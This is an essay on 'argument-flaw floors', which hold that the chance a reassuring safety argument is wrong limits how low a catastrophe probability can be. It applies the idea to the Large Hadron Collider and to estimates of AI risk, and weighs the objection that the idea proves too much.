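# Do argument-flaw floors prove too much? Speculative catastrophe claims and the chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

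## How the chance of a flawed argument sets a floor under a probability

An argument-flaw floor is a lower limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Arguments for dismissing a catastrophe are sometimes wrong, and the chance that such an argument is wrong limits how small a probability anyone can reasonably draw from it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) worked out this reasoning for physics experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Others have since used this reasoning against people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million or less. Critics reply that it proves too much, meaning that it would also establish absurd conclusions. Any doomsday story, however silly, would seem to have a probability high enough to act on. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what the floor is, which takes a little arithmetic to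 work out.

### The formula

Suppose scientists study a possible catastrophe and report that its probability is one in a billion. What should a reader of the report believe?

When scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that figure is its probability *provided that their reasoning holds up*. It leaves out the chance that they relied on a bad theory or dropped a minus sign, so Ord and colleagues call it naïve to take one in a billion as the answer. The reasoning may look sound, but among a billion arguments, many of the flawed ones would look sound too. The scientists can't fully correct for this themselves. They can support a weak step with a second, separate argument for the same point, but they would need a further argument, outside the original one, to account for the chance that the whole fails.

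Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the safety argument is sound", where a safety argument is any argument that the catastrophe is impossible or extremely unlikely. The axioms of probability then give

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

The upright bar means "given that" and the sign ¬ means "not". Term by term:

- P(X) is the probability of the catastrophe, all things considered. This is what the reader wants.
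- P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the safety argument is sound. This is the one in a billion, and it is all the report contains.
- P(A) is the probability that the safety argument is sound.
- P(¬A) is the probability that it is unsound, or 1 − P(A). Call this the flaw rate.
- P(X|¬A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the safety argument turns out to be unsound. Call this the fallback probability, since it is what the reader has to fall back on.

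Both products on the right are zero or more. Drop P(X|A)·P(A), and what remains cannot be larger than the total:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

The argument-flaw floor is the flaw rate times the fallback probability. It applies even when the experts conclude that the catastrophe is impossible. P(X|A) is then zero, and the probability of the catastrophe equals the floor.

Ord and colleagues count an argument as sound if it has an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. Working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, takes a theory of gravity, a model (the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and a decision about which other planets to ignore) and a calculation without mistakes. A theory can be adequate without being true. Newton's mechanics is strictly false but accurate enough for most asteroids. Ord and colleagues write T, M and C for the three conditions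 and assume that calculation errors are independent of the choice of theory and model, so the probability that the argument is sound is P(A) = P(T)·P(M|T)·P(C). If each stage had a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, the argument would have about a three in a thousand chance of being flawed.

In their example, the argument looks very solid, so they set the flaw rate at one in a thousand. They also think the catastrophe is very unlikely even if the argument fails, so they set the fallback probability at one in a thousand too. In the full formula, the sound branch contributes 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, just under one in a billion, and the flawed branch contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

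Almost none of that total comes from the report's estimate. If the scientists had estimated one in a trillion, the total would still have been about one in a million. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be roughly a thousand to one that the report had contained a mistake, rather than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

### Two factors, and only one of them is about error

The floor is the flaw rate multiplied by the fallback probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that you are wrong does not mean the catastrophe has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. At that flaw rate, a fallback probability of one in ten gives a floor of one in 10,000, and a fallback probability of one in a million gives a floor of one in a billion, which was the report's original figure.

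In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) asks how a court should judge a claim that an experiment endangers the planet. He agrees that when experts compute a tiny probability of disaster, the chance of an error in their work is much larger. But he adds that a mistaken safety assessment would not make the experiment dangerous, so he treats the chance of error as roughly a ceiling on the risk rather than a floor.

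The ceiling and the floor are compatible. The fallback probability lies between 0 and 1, so the flawed branch adds between zero and the flaw rate to the total probability. Someone who knows only that a safety argument has a 1% chance of being unsound knows that the risk is at most about 1%. To get a floor above zero, they must also assign a positive fallback probability, and evidence about how often experts make mistakes doesn't provide that number. Ord and colleagues admit that it is generally harder to estimate than the flaw rate. In their worked example they assume a value instead of estimating it. That is reasonable in an illustration, but most of the later dispute about doomsday stories is over that assumed value.

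### Why the correction goes up

Doubt about an argument might seem to cut both ways. If the experts are wrong, perhaps the true risk is even lower than they thought. Ord and colleagues grant this for estimates in general and deny it for very small ones. A rearrangement of their formula makes the reason plain:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A)·[P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The reader's probability ends up above the report's figure exactly when the fallback probability is above that figure. If the report's figure is one in a billion, nearly any fallback probability is higher. The correction would lower the reader's probability below the report's figure only if the reader thought the catastrophe less likely than one in a billion after losing the main reason for thinking it unlikely.

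Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument hardly changes a moderate estimate. If a report puts a risk at 10%, and the flaw rate and the fallback probability are still one in a thousand each, the corrected figure is 9.99%, slightly lower than the original. If the catastrophe is instead certain when the report is wrong, the figure is 10.09%. Neither difference would change anyone's decision. Ord and colleagues make the same comparison with an error term that would double a risk of 0.001% but raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

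When an argument gives a probability close to 1, doubt about the argument has the opposite effect and lowers the probability. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a blog post from December 2010, gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning at more than 999,999,999 in a billion. Its author would be much less sure of the result if he knew nothing else about the race.

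An obvious objection is that the paper about flawed arguments may itself be flawed. The paper addresses this with a calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its method is wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. Then the probability of the catastrophe in the example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is a tenth of what the method gives, but still a hundred times the report's figure.

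### Expected value and the Large Hadron Collider

Moving a probability from one in a billion to one in a million is a tiny change in absolute terms, and whether it matters depends on the stakes. The usual way to combine probability and stakes is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) gives a simple example. US regulators generally value a statistical life at $10 million, so sparing one person a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000. By the same arithmetic, an extra one in a million chance of a house fire is negligible, but the same increase in the chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

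Ord and colleagues applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that the physics laboratory CERN was about to switch on. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. CERN's physicists had responded with several overlapping safety arguments. Johnson reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the main safety paper, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure was the chance that a particular white dwarf star would have survived if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes at the collider. Anyone who claimed that the risk itself was this small, while allowing a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, would need a fallback probability below 10⁻³⁶.

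But the calculation in *Probing the Improbable* starts with how much risk people might tolerate and works back to what they would have to believe to tolerate this one. It doesn't try to estimate the risk itself.

The destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the world's population when the paper was written. It would also wipe out all future generations, which the authors suspect may be the greater loss, but they leave that out and say only that the outcome is *at least* as bad as 6.5 billion deaths. A probability p of it is then at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths. Saying "at least" also lets them avoid arguing about attitudes to risk, since people who are averse to risking catastrophe would count such a risk as worse than its expected value.

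Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. Then P(X) must be no higher than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 6.5 million. The floor, which is the flaw rate times the fallback probability, is at or below P(X), so it cannot exceed that limit either.

Then the flaw rate. Going by error rates elsewhere in science, the authors think one in 1,000 would already be optimistic, but for the sake of argument they grant one in 10,000. Divide 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻⁴ and the result is 1.5 × 10⁻³. So the fallback probability must be below 0.15%. (With a flaw rate of one in 1,000 it would have to be below 0.015%.)

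A person who accepts that limit and that flaw rate, and who wants to switch the machine on, has to believe that even if the safety argument contains a serious mistake, the chance of the collider destroying the Earth is less than about one in 650. Ord and colleagues thought this too bold to believe without a substantive argument, and said that the existing safety report should not be the last word. They also stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

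Nothing in the calculation shows that the fallback probability is as high as 0.15%. The paper itself says that we have very little idea what value to give it. A physicist might well think that the chance of a planet-destroying black hole is far below 0.15%, whether or not the safety report is sound, and he could be right. But he can't cite the report as his reason, because the fallback probability is by definition the chance of disaster if the report's argument fails. He needs some other reason, which may not be hard to find for the collider but may be for other catastrophes.

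### One in a million on a drop-down menu

The reasoning reached a wider public in August 2015, in an argument about AI and charity. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, had criticised the effective altruism movement, whose members try to calculate where their money does the most good. Some of them favoured work against human extinction, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Matthews objected that with a number that large, the conclusion depends entirely on a probability that people simply make up. A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group working on AI risk, saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation if it lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, but far less than one if it lowers the chance by something like 10⁻⁶⁶. Matthews saw no way to tell which figure was right.

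The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that anyone could rule out Matthews's figure of 10⁻⁶⁶, because nothing ever has a probability that low. As an illustration, he imagined a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all striking the same researcher in the same second, along with two lottery wins and a tied presidential election. The combined probability was about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure.

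One in a million sounds far more sensible, and that figure came up within days. The Global Priorities Project, a group that compared ways of doing good, released a calculator for readers' own guesses about AI. One question asked how likely dangerous superintelligence was within a century, with answers from 90% down to 0.01%. Readers complained that the options didn't go low enough. One wrote that he put even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". The difference affects estimates of how much safety research helps. The forum post *How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced a tool from the same project that asked users for the total existential risk from advanced AI and the share of bad outcomes that extra safety research would avert. Lowering the total risk from 0.01% to one in a million reduces the estimated good from that research a hundredfold.

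Alexander's reply, again on Slate Star Codex, relied partly on experiments about overconfidence. He also made the point about flawed arguments, without using a formula. He argued that anyone who gives a probability of one in a million is also claiming that there is only a one in a million chance that they chose the wrong model, missed something or miscalculated.

Read literally, that is too strong. A person can admit to a one in a thousand chance of having the wrong model and still arrive at one in a million, so long as his fallback probability is low enough. Alexander's sentence has the flaw rate in it and leaves the fallback probability out. His examples do better. Suppose someone is certain that AI is too hard for this century's scientists. There may be a 1% chance, Alexander suggests, that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than any who have lived, and a 1% chance that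 such people would then build AI. That already gives one in 10,000. Or suppose there is a 10% chance that the hard part of designing a brain is over by the time you have a rat's, and a 10% chance that researchers reach the level of a rat this century. That gives one in a hundred. In both cases he names a particular way for the sceptic's argument to fail *and* puts a number on what happens if it does. (Both are about whether human-level AI arrives at all. To get to a catastrophe one would have to multiply by a further probability, that its arrival ends badly.)

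None of these people thought the case for working on AI safety had to rest on minute probabilities. Alexander wrote in Slate Star Codex that the AI risk movement seldom used the argument Matthews attacked. That argument is related to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dominates the calculation. MIRI likewise called it a common misconception that the case depends on a very small chance of disaster. The floor had a narrower use, as a reply to people who put the chance at one in a million and considered the matter closed.

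Alexander also didn't think that a higher probability called for drastic action. He told readers who worried about a disproportionate response to small risks that he wanted an exactly proportionate one. He had heard, but hadn't confirmed, that ten times as many researchers then studied dung beetles as AI risk. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that if the risk was one in 1,000 rather than one in a million, perhaps the two fields should be about the same size.

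## The objection that the floor would admit every doomsday claim

If nobody can be sure to one part in a million that AI won't cause a catastrophe, it is fair to ask whether the same is true of other doomsday claims. Critics say that if the same reasoning also works for a doomsday story everyone agrees is silly, it doesn't work for AI either.

### What "proving too much" can show

This is an old way of arguing. The medieval theologian Anselm argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, that existing is greater than not existing, and that God therefore exists. His critic Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove that a perfect island exists. There is no perfect island, so something must be wrong with Anselm's argument.

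The island example doesn't show what is wrong with the argument. The philosopher Mizrahi points out in *On Proving Too Much* (2013) that a critic who makes this charge could mean several things. The critic could mean that the argument has a false premise or an invalid form, since a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. Or the critic may mean only that the argument is inconclusive, because equally good reasons would support something implausible. Mizrahi urges critics to decide which they mean.

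The parallel also fails if the silly story doesn't meet a premise that the serious claim meets. The silly conclusion then doesn't follow, and the original argument is unharmed, so it helps to write the premises out.

1. Every safety argument has at least some fixed chance of being flawed.
2. If a safety argument is flawed, the catastrophe has at least some fixed probability.
3. So every catastrophe claim has a probability at or above one fixed floor.
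4. People can invent catastrophe claims without limit, and can make the stakes as high as they like.
5. Any probability at or above the floor, at high enough stakes, demands action.

The conclusion is that people must act on absurd claims.

The third line follows from the first two by the floor formula. If both minimums are one in a thousand, for instance, every catastrophe has a probability of at least one in a million. A single minimum of this kind that applies to every claim, whatever its content, is a uniform floor. The remaining steps also follow, so anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject a premise, but the objection can't show which one.

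### Does anyone believe in a uniform floor?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg don't set one floor for every claim. They use one in a thousand for two probabilities in a single imaginary report, and they say that if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, nobody could run a lottery.

But other people have come close. *Advancing Certainty*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asking himself whether he could make a million statements as well founded as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong about once. He said he couldn't. The post's author disagrees with him, and thinks people in those circles are so afraid of overconfidence that they overcorrect. Alexander set readers of Slate Star Codex the same test for predictions about technology, and worked out that a million of them would fill about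 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. A reader could conclude from these examples that people can't reach one-in-a-million confidence on any subject.

*Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a 2011 LessWrong post, contains a dialogue that applies this reasoning to funding. One speaker has a model in which a billion-dollar project lowers the risk of human extinction by one in 100,000. With 10²⁵ years of healthy life at stake, that comes to 100 billion years saved per dollar. The other speaker thinks the model is wrong. The first replies that it surely has at least a one in 100,000 chance of being right, since plenty of smart people believe it. Even after multiplying by that chance, the first speaker argues, the project saves a million years of healthy life per dollar, far more than any ordinary charity.

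The first speaker never says why the chance should be one in 100,000 rather than one in 100 billion. The number comes from a general feeling about how sure a person should be, and it would be the same for any model that many smart people believed.

### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely disprove that doing so will destroy the world, so the argument might seem to forbid dropping pencils or doing anything else.

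The problem looks worse with numbers attached. We consider pencils safe to drop because there is no known way for a falling pencil to destroy the planet. If we assign that argument the same flaw rate and fallback probability as the imaginary report, each dropped pencil has a one in a million chance of ending the world. That is 6,500 expected deaths per pencil, six and a half times the illustrative limit for the entire Large Hadron Collider.

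The suspicious number is the fallback probability. Suppose physicists really have missed something about falling pencils. It still doesn't seem at all likely that the next one will end the world, and there is some evidence on the point. If each drop carried an independent one in a million risk, the chance of disaster would reach 63% after a million drops, and the chance of surviving ten million would be about one in 22,000. People have surely dropped more pencils than that. (A clean record is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be around to write down the other result.)

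Ord and colleagues instead give as their main answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance. Here they dispute only that the probability gives anyone a reason to hold on to the pencil, not the probability itself.

### The time of carols

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, from December 2025, the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of effective altruism, criticizes a habit of argument. When someone objects that a grand claim about the future is implausible and poorly supported, its defenders offer no new evidence. They reply that the claim surely deserves *some* probability, and that some is enough when so much is at stake.

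Thorstad mainly has in mind the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. Surviving the present is worth far more if a long, safe future follows. He quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who gives Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives a 0.01% chance of being right, and concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by even one part in 10²⁰ creates 10²⁸ lives.

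Like an argument-flaw floor, this exchange relies on the idea that a low probability needs a special defence that a moderate one doesn't. It isn't quite such a floor, since nobody in it multiplies a flaw rate by a fallback probability.

Thorstad replies that anyone can name more such claims, which he calls playing the naming game. The best-known example is an objection to Pascal's Wager, which says that even a small chance of an infinitely rewarding God is reason enough to believe. The objector names a different god who sends believers to hell. For the long-term future, Thorstad names the time of carols, in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He also names the time of Carol, in which a dictator called Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. Answering with a benevolent Darryl would be pointless, because the other side can always name somebody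 else. The sensible answer is that both stories are implausible. Thorstad says he would happily give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

That figure is hard to defend. If his reasons for dismissing the carols have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, he would need a fallback probability under 10⁻⁹⁷, and it's not clear how anyone could know that the probability of any behaviour by future people, however peculiar, is that low.

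A more detailed version of the story does have a probability that low, though. Suppose the captives hear the same seventy carols over and over in one particular order. Seventy carols can be arranged in more than 10¹⁰⁰ orders, and at most one of them can be the order the captives hear. Unless there is some reason to favour one order, each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even if endless carols are certain. Assigning such a small probability therefore doesn't require overconfidence.

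Thorstad's better argument is that most strong claims about the long-term future must have very low probabilities, because competing claims can't be true together. This establishes that most of them are improbable, but not which ones. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised, replied that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. Their underlying disagreement is about how to judge the credibility of such claims.

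### Why a uniform floor is incoherent

Thorstad's point about competing claims has a short proof, and it is fatal to the uniform floor.

Suppose every catastrophe claim has a probability of at least f, where f is greater than zero. If n claims are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities, which is at least n × f. Since no probability can be more than 1, n can be at most 1/f. If the floor is one in a million, there can be at most a million such claims.

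Mutually exclusive doomsday claims are easy to construct, because the Earth can be destroyed only once. One claim might be that it will be destroyed in the first second after midnight tonight, another that it will be destroyed in the next second, and so on. There is a decent safety argument against each of these. But if each claim has a probability of at least one in a million, the probabilities add up to certainty after a million seconds, which is less than twelve days. With a floor of one in a thousand, this takes less than 17 minutes. With a floor of one in a billion, it takes about 32 years, but making a separate claim for each thousandth of a second reduces that to less than twelve days.

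Commenters on LessWrong had noticed the problem by 2008. In the thread under *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, one of them objected to a rough guess of one in a thousand for the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth. The guess was based on how often small minorities of scientists turn out to be right, and the same reasoning would give one in a thousand to every minority view. The person defending the guess agreed that 1,001 mutually exclusive minority views would then have a total probability above 1, but said the solution was to avoid applying the rule overzealously. That is reasonable for a rule of thumb, but it doesn't settle when the rule applies, which is what people disagree about.

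The proof does no damage to the floor formula, which is true of every one of those million claims. For mutually exclusive catastrophes X₁, X₂ and so on, with safety arguments A₁, A₂ and so on, the separate floors add up to no more than 1:

P(X₁|¬A₁)·P(¬A₁) + P(X₂|¬A₂)·P(¬A₂) + … ≤ 1

Suppose every safety argument has a flaw rate of at least one in a thousand. The fallback probabilities can then add up to no more than 1,000. Among a million claims they average at most one in a thousand, and among a billion claims at most one in a million. So a person can believe that all safety arguments are fairly unreliable, without exception, and still be perfectly coherent. That person just can't go on believing that a flawed argument always leaves the catastrophe with the same minimum probability. (One could instead keep the minimum fallback probability and let the flaw rates shrink. The arithmetic permits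 either.)

If Bob has one of the billion tickets in a lottery, his chance of winning is one in a billion. That reasoning could be flawed because the lottery might be fixed. But as *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* explains, there is no more reason to think it's fixed in favour of Bob than in favour of anyone else, so his chance is still one in a billion even if the argument is flawed in this way.

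Sceptics about AI risk have used this objection. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* rejects the idea that probabilities in large systems have a constant lower limit such as 1%, and gives coin flips as a trivial counterexample. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins less than one in a trillion.

Forty heads in a row is a poor example. If there is even a one in a million chance that a prankster has swapped in two-headed coins, the chance of 40 heads is also about one in a million, and the one in a trillion chance of getting them from fair coins is irrelevant. A particular jumbled sequence of 40 heads and tails is just as improbable with fair coins, but its floor is much lower, because no ordinary prank would produce that sequence rather than another.

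### Claims that could all be true

Many doomsday stories don't exclude each other. For example, a particle accelerator and a falling pencil might both be dangerous. The proof doesn't apply to such stories, but giving them all the same floor still has strange results.

If n claims are independent and each has probability f, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a floor of one in a million, a thousand claims give a total risk of about 0.1%. A hundred thousand give 9.5%, a million give 63%, and three million give 95%. With a floor of one in a thousand, 3,000 claims give 95%.

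The total grows with the number of doomsday stories people make up, which is odder than its size. Someone who invented enough of them could noticeably shorten humanity's estimated life expectancy.

This still falls short of a contradiction. The claims may not be independent, and if they all came true or failed together, the total probability would stay at one in a million. Safety arguments that share an assumption could behave somewhat like this, since one mistake in basic physics might invalidate many of them at once. A sufficiently pessimistic person could also accept the 95% figure.

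### Invalid, useless or misused

Critics mean different things when they say that the floor proves too much. Some think that doubt about a safety argument supports no floor at all. Randall, a commenter on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post about the paper by Ord and colleagues, argued, much as Johnson did, that a flaw would mean only that nobody had proved the collider safe. A commenter on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* went further, arguing that disaster would be less likely if the physics were nonsense. The commenter reasoned that the fear of microscopic black holes comes from the same physics that predicts their evaporation, so without that physics there is less reason to expect such black holes.

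This is a good argument for a low fallback probability, but getting rid of the floor would require a fallback probability of zero. The commenter himself says the danger would be real only if some other theory were true, one that predicts the black holes but has them evaporate far more slowly. That may be very unlikely, but its probability isn't zero. The charge of invalidity therefore holds against the uniform floor but not against the formula.

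A milder complaint is that the floor is valid but useless for choosing what to work on, because every claim has one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* observes that governments have to prioritise, and that they don't worry much about alien invasions. If AI and alien invasions had the same floor, the floor would give governments no reason to treat them differently.

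The floor can also support opposite actions. The 2011 post with the dialogue mentions an essay by Alan Dawrst, who thinks there is a small but non-negligible chance that people will one day create infinitely many universes in a laboratory, full of suffering creatures. Someone who agrees with him about the suffering should apparently drop everything to prevent this, while someone who thinks the creatures' lives would be good on the whole should drop everything to bring it about. The post raises the worry that the dialogue's reasoning would support many courses of action "at odds with one another". Whether the floor is useless depends on whether anyone can estimate fallback probabilities well enough to tell one claim from another.

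In the mildest version of the objection, the floor is valid and could even be useful, but people misuse it to avoid making estimates. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, a Physics World column, complains about people who bring up unknown dangers to promote some course of action, such as closing particle colliders. His example is a Huffington Post article by a poet and painter who thought the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the world but was vague about how. Thorstad's complaint about "manufactured probabilities" is another objection of this kind.

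Ord and colleagues asked for further work on the numbers in their calculation by a group that included more than theoretical physicists. That is a more modest request than closure, so a person can accept their use of the floor and reject the poet's.

### Which premise to give up

Nobody seriously denies that people can invent doomsday claims without limit, so those who reply to the objection dispute its other premises. Some think the floor should depend on a claim's antecedent plausibility, meaning how likely it was before anyone heard the argument for or against it. They deny premise 2, that a flawed safety argument always leaves the catastrophe with the same minimum probability. Others think the floor should depend on how much scrutiny the safety argument has survived, so they deny premise 1, that the chance of a flaw is fixed. Those who take the numbers from a reference class, a set of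 similar past cases, can deny both premises, since different sets may give different flaw rates and different fallback probabilities.

All of these replace the uniform floor with a scaled floor, which uses separate estimates of the flaw rate and fallback probability for each claim. This blocks the third line of the objection.

The remaining option is to leave the probabilities unchanged and deny premise 5, that a high enough stake turns any probability above the floor into a reason to act. One way to do this is to claim that the pencil's risks cancel. A commenter in the 2008 thread also rejected the premise. He said everyone knew that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth was greater than one in a million, but that nobody would do anything to stop it, for the same reason that nobody would pay Pascal's mugger.

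## Should the floor depend on how plausible the claim was to begin with?

The pencil story is harder to believe than the collider story, even without a safety report. It would be odd if a flaw in each safety argument made the two catastrophes equally probable. Those who deny premise 2 say that if the argument fails, you go back to whatever you believed before you heard it.

### Back to the earlier probability

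Alexander gave a simple version of this in 2010, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. People on LessWrong had been discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world. One commenter put the chance of disaster at one in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without doing any harm. Alexander thought it presumptuous to be more than 99% sure of such a simple argument on such a complicated subject. He pointed out that an argument you trust at 99% can lower your probability of disaster by a factor of 100 at most.

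Suppose that before you heard the cosmic-ray argument, you gave the collider a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth. There is a 1% chance that the argument is worthless, and if it is, you have no reason to change that estimate. That possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to your final probability, however small the risk would be if the argument were sound.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. Black holes made by cosmic rays might move fast enough to fly straight through the Earth, while those made in the collider might not. Giddings and Mangano, the physicists who pointed this out, replaced the argument with the more complicated one about white dwarf stars.

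In general, write p for the probability you gave the catastrophe before you heard the safety argument. If a failed argument returns you to p, then p is the fallback probability, and the floor is

P(X) ≥ p·P(¬A)

If p is 10⁻¹² and the flaw rate is 10⁻³, the floor is 10⁻¹⁵, against 10⁻⁶ for the imaginary report of Ord and colleagues.

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of this catastrophe at 10⁻²⁰. The full formula gives about 10⁻¹⁵, so doubt about the report multiplies its figure by 100,000. But the result is still a thousandth of p, the probability you assigned before the report. The formula is now a weighted average of the report's figure and p, so the result must lie between them. Suspecting a flaw can therefore make the report less reassuring, but it can't leave you more worried than you were before reading it.

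This would justify dismissing the silly stories if their prior probabilities really are that low. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a catastrophe that would kill 6.5 billion people amounts to less than a hundred-thousandth of an expected death.

### When a flaw is bad news

The calculation assumes, often correctly, that a flawed argument is no evidence for or against its conclusion. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a person who knows nothing about an election and then hears from someone insane that an angel has declared the incumbent virtually certain to win. The person should stay at 50%. *piling bounded arguments*, a LessWrong post about debating, makes the same point with a more reasonable argument. A listener starts at 20%, hears an argument that doubles the odds, and moves to 33%. If someone then casts doubt on the argument, the listener moves back towards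 20% but normally has no reason to go below it.

The flaw in the cosmic ray argument was of this harmless kind. It removed a reason to think the collider was safe, but gave no reason to think the collider would make black holes.

Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in March 1954, was different. Ord and colleagues use it as an example of a bad model in a serious experiment with known high stakes. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers had neglected lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Someone who had spotted the mistake the day before shouldn't simply have gone back to their earlier guess about the yield, because they would have learned that the bomb contained fuel nobody had counted.

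Scientists' motives matter too. Physicists might write a convincing safety report on every harmless experiment, with a serious flaw in one report in a thousand. Any report that calls a deadly experiment harmless must be flawed. If the physicists usually notice the danger, and write a convincing report on only one deadly experiment in a thousand, then flawed reports are equally common for deadly and harmless experiments. Learning that a report is flawed then leaves the probability that the experiment is deadly at p, as the simple formula assumes.

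But suppose the physicists badly want to run their machines, and would write a convincing report on every deadly experiment too. Flawed reports are then a thousand times as common for deadly experiments as for harmless ones. If p is very small, the fallback probability is about 1,000 × p, and multiplying that by the flaw rate of one in a thousand gives a floor of p. The report hasn't lowered the probability at all, because the physicists would have written something equally convincing whatever the truth was.

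For small p, the general version is

P(X) ≥ k·p·P(¬A), approximately

where k is the number of times more common convincing but flawed reports are for deadly experiments than for harmless ones. The simple formula is the case where k is 1. In the example, even the most biased physicists can only bring the floor back up to p. (It could go higher if deadly experiments attracted convincing safety reports more often than harmless ones did. That isn't absurd, since nobody commissions a safety report on pencils.) *Discovering* a flaw is another matter, because the flaw rate is then 1 and the probability becomes k × p, which may be far above where you started.

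A weak argument can also count against its conclusion more mildly. One contributor to *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* usually finds a strong-sounding argument less persuasive when several weak ones accompany it. Each argument is evidence about both the conclusion and whoever produced the argument. *piling bounded arguments* makes a similar exception to its own rule when the listener had expected a better argument.

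That exception probably covers most people who have an opinion about particle colliders. They think a disaster is very unlikely, partly because they assume physicists have checked. If the physicists' argument fails, these people can't keep their old estimate, since it already assumed a good argument existed. The p in the formula has to be the probability they would have given without that assumption, which may be much higher.

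### What makes a claim implausible

So the reply works only if the silly stories have very low values of p for reasons that don't depend on the safety argument. Alexander discussed where such low values can come from while arguing against overconfidence about AI in 2015.

He compares a prediction to throwing a dart. If half of the board is red and half is blue, only an extraordinary player could claim a one in a million chance of missing the red. If all but a millionth of the board is red, anybody who can hit the board can make the same claim, because the blue patch is so small.

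With a big enough lottery, Alexander's test of a million similar statements is easy to pass. You name a million ticket holders and write that each one won't win.

Religious claims are harder. A Christian might say that either Jesus is God or he isn't, so the chance is 50%. The atheist in Alexander's example answers that Allah, Vishnu, Ahura Mazda and some man nobody has heard of are also candidates, so the Christian has counted one small possibility as half of the total. The Christian then says that either there is a Hell or there isn't, which leaves no list of rivals to point to. Alexander answers that Hell requires mechanisms for telling good people from evil ones, sending the evil souls to a particular place and punishing them there. Most possible universes don't include all of these. He admits that making this argument properly would take a formal account of why simpler hypotheses are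 more probable.

Thorstad's time of carols is implausible for the same reason as Hell. Somebody would have to gain power over all of humanity, want to tie people up rather than just rule them, choose carols, and keep it going indefinitely. If each of these has a one in a thousand chance given the ones before it, the story has a probability of 10⁻¹². The numbers are invented, but they show how several unlikely conditions can produce a very small p without anyone claiming special insight into the future.

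The claim that a falling pencil could destroy the world is implausible for a slightly different reason. Nobody can say how it would happen. A believer has to suppose both that there is an unknown law of nature and that this law makes falling pencils deadly. The fear that colliders would produce strangelets, small clumps of a hypothetical kind of matter, also depends on several conditions, which Ord and colleagues list. Strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider would have to make negatively charged clumps of it, and the clumps would have to react readily enough with ordinary nuclei to convert the planet. But physicists can investigate these conditions, and some of them came from the physics literature rather than from someone trying to think of a disaster.

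### How counting goes wrong

This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse. Alexander warned of this before the 2016 election, using Hillary Clinton as his example. Around 150 million Americans were eligible to be president, so one could say that her chance of winning was one in 150 million. This is obviously wrong, but explaining why is harder, as he notes. He suggests that we have information that makes some candidates more likely to win than others. Clinton was ahead in the polls, and candidates with her sort of lead win about half the time.

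Counting possibilities gives a probability only if there's no reason to favour one over another. That is nearly true of lottery tickets, but some doomsday stories are more plausible than others, and their number depends on how finely someone divides them.

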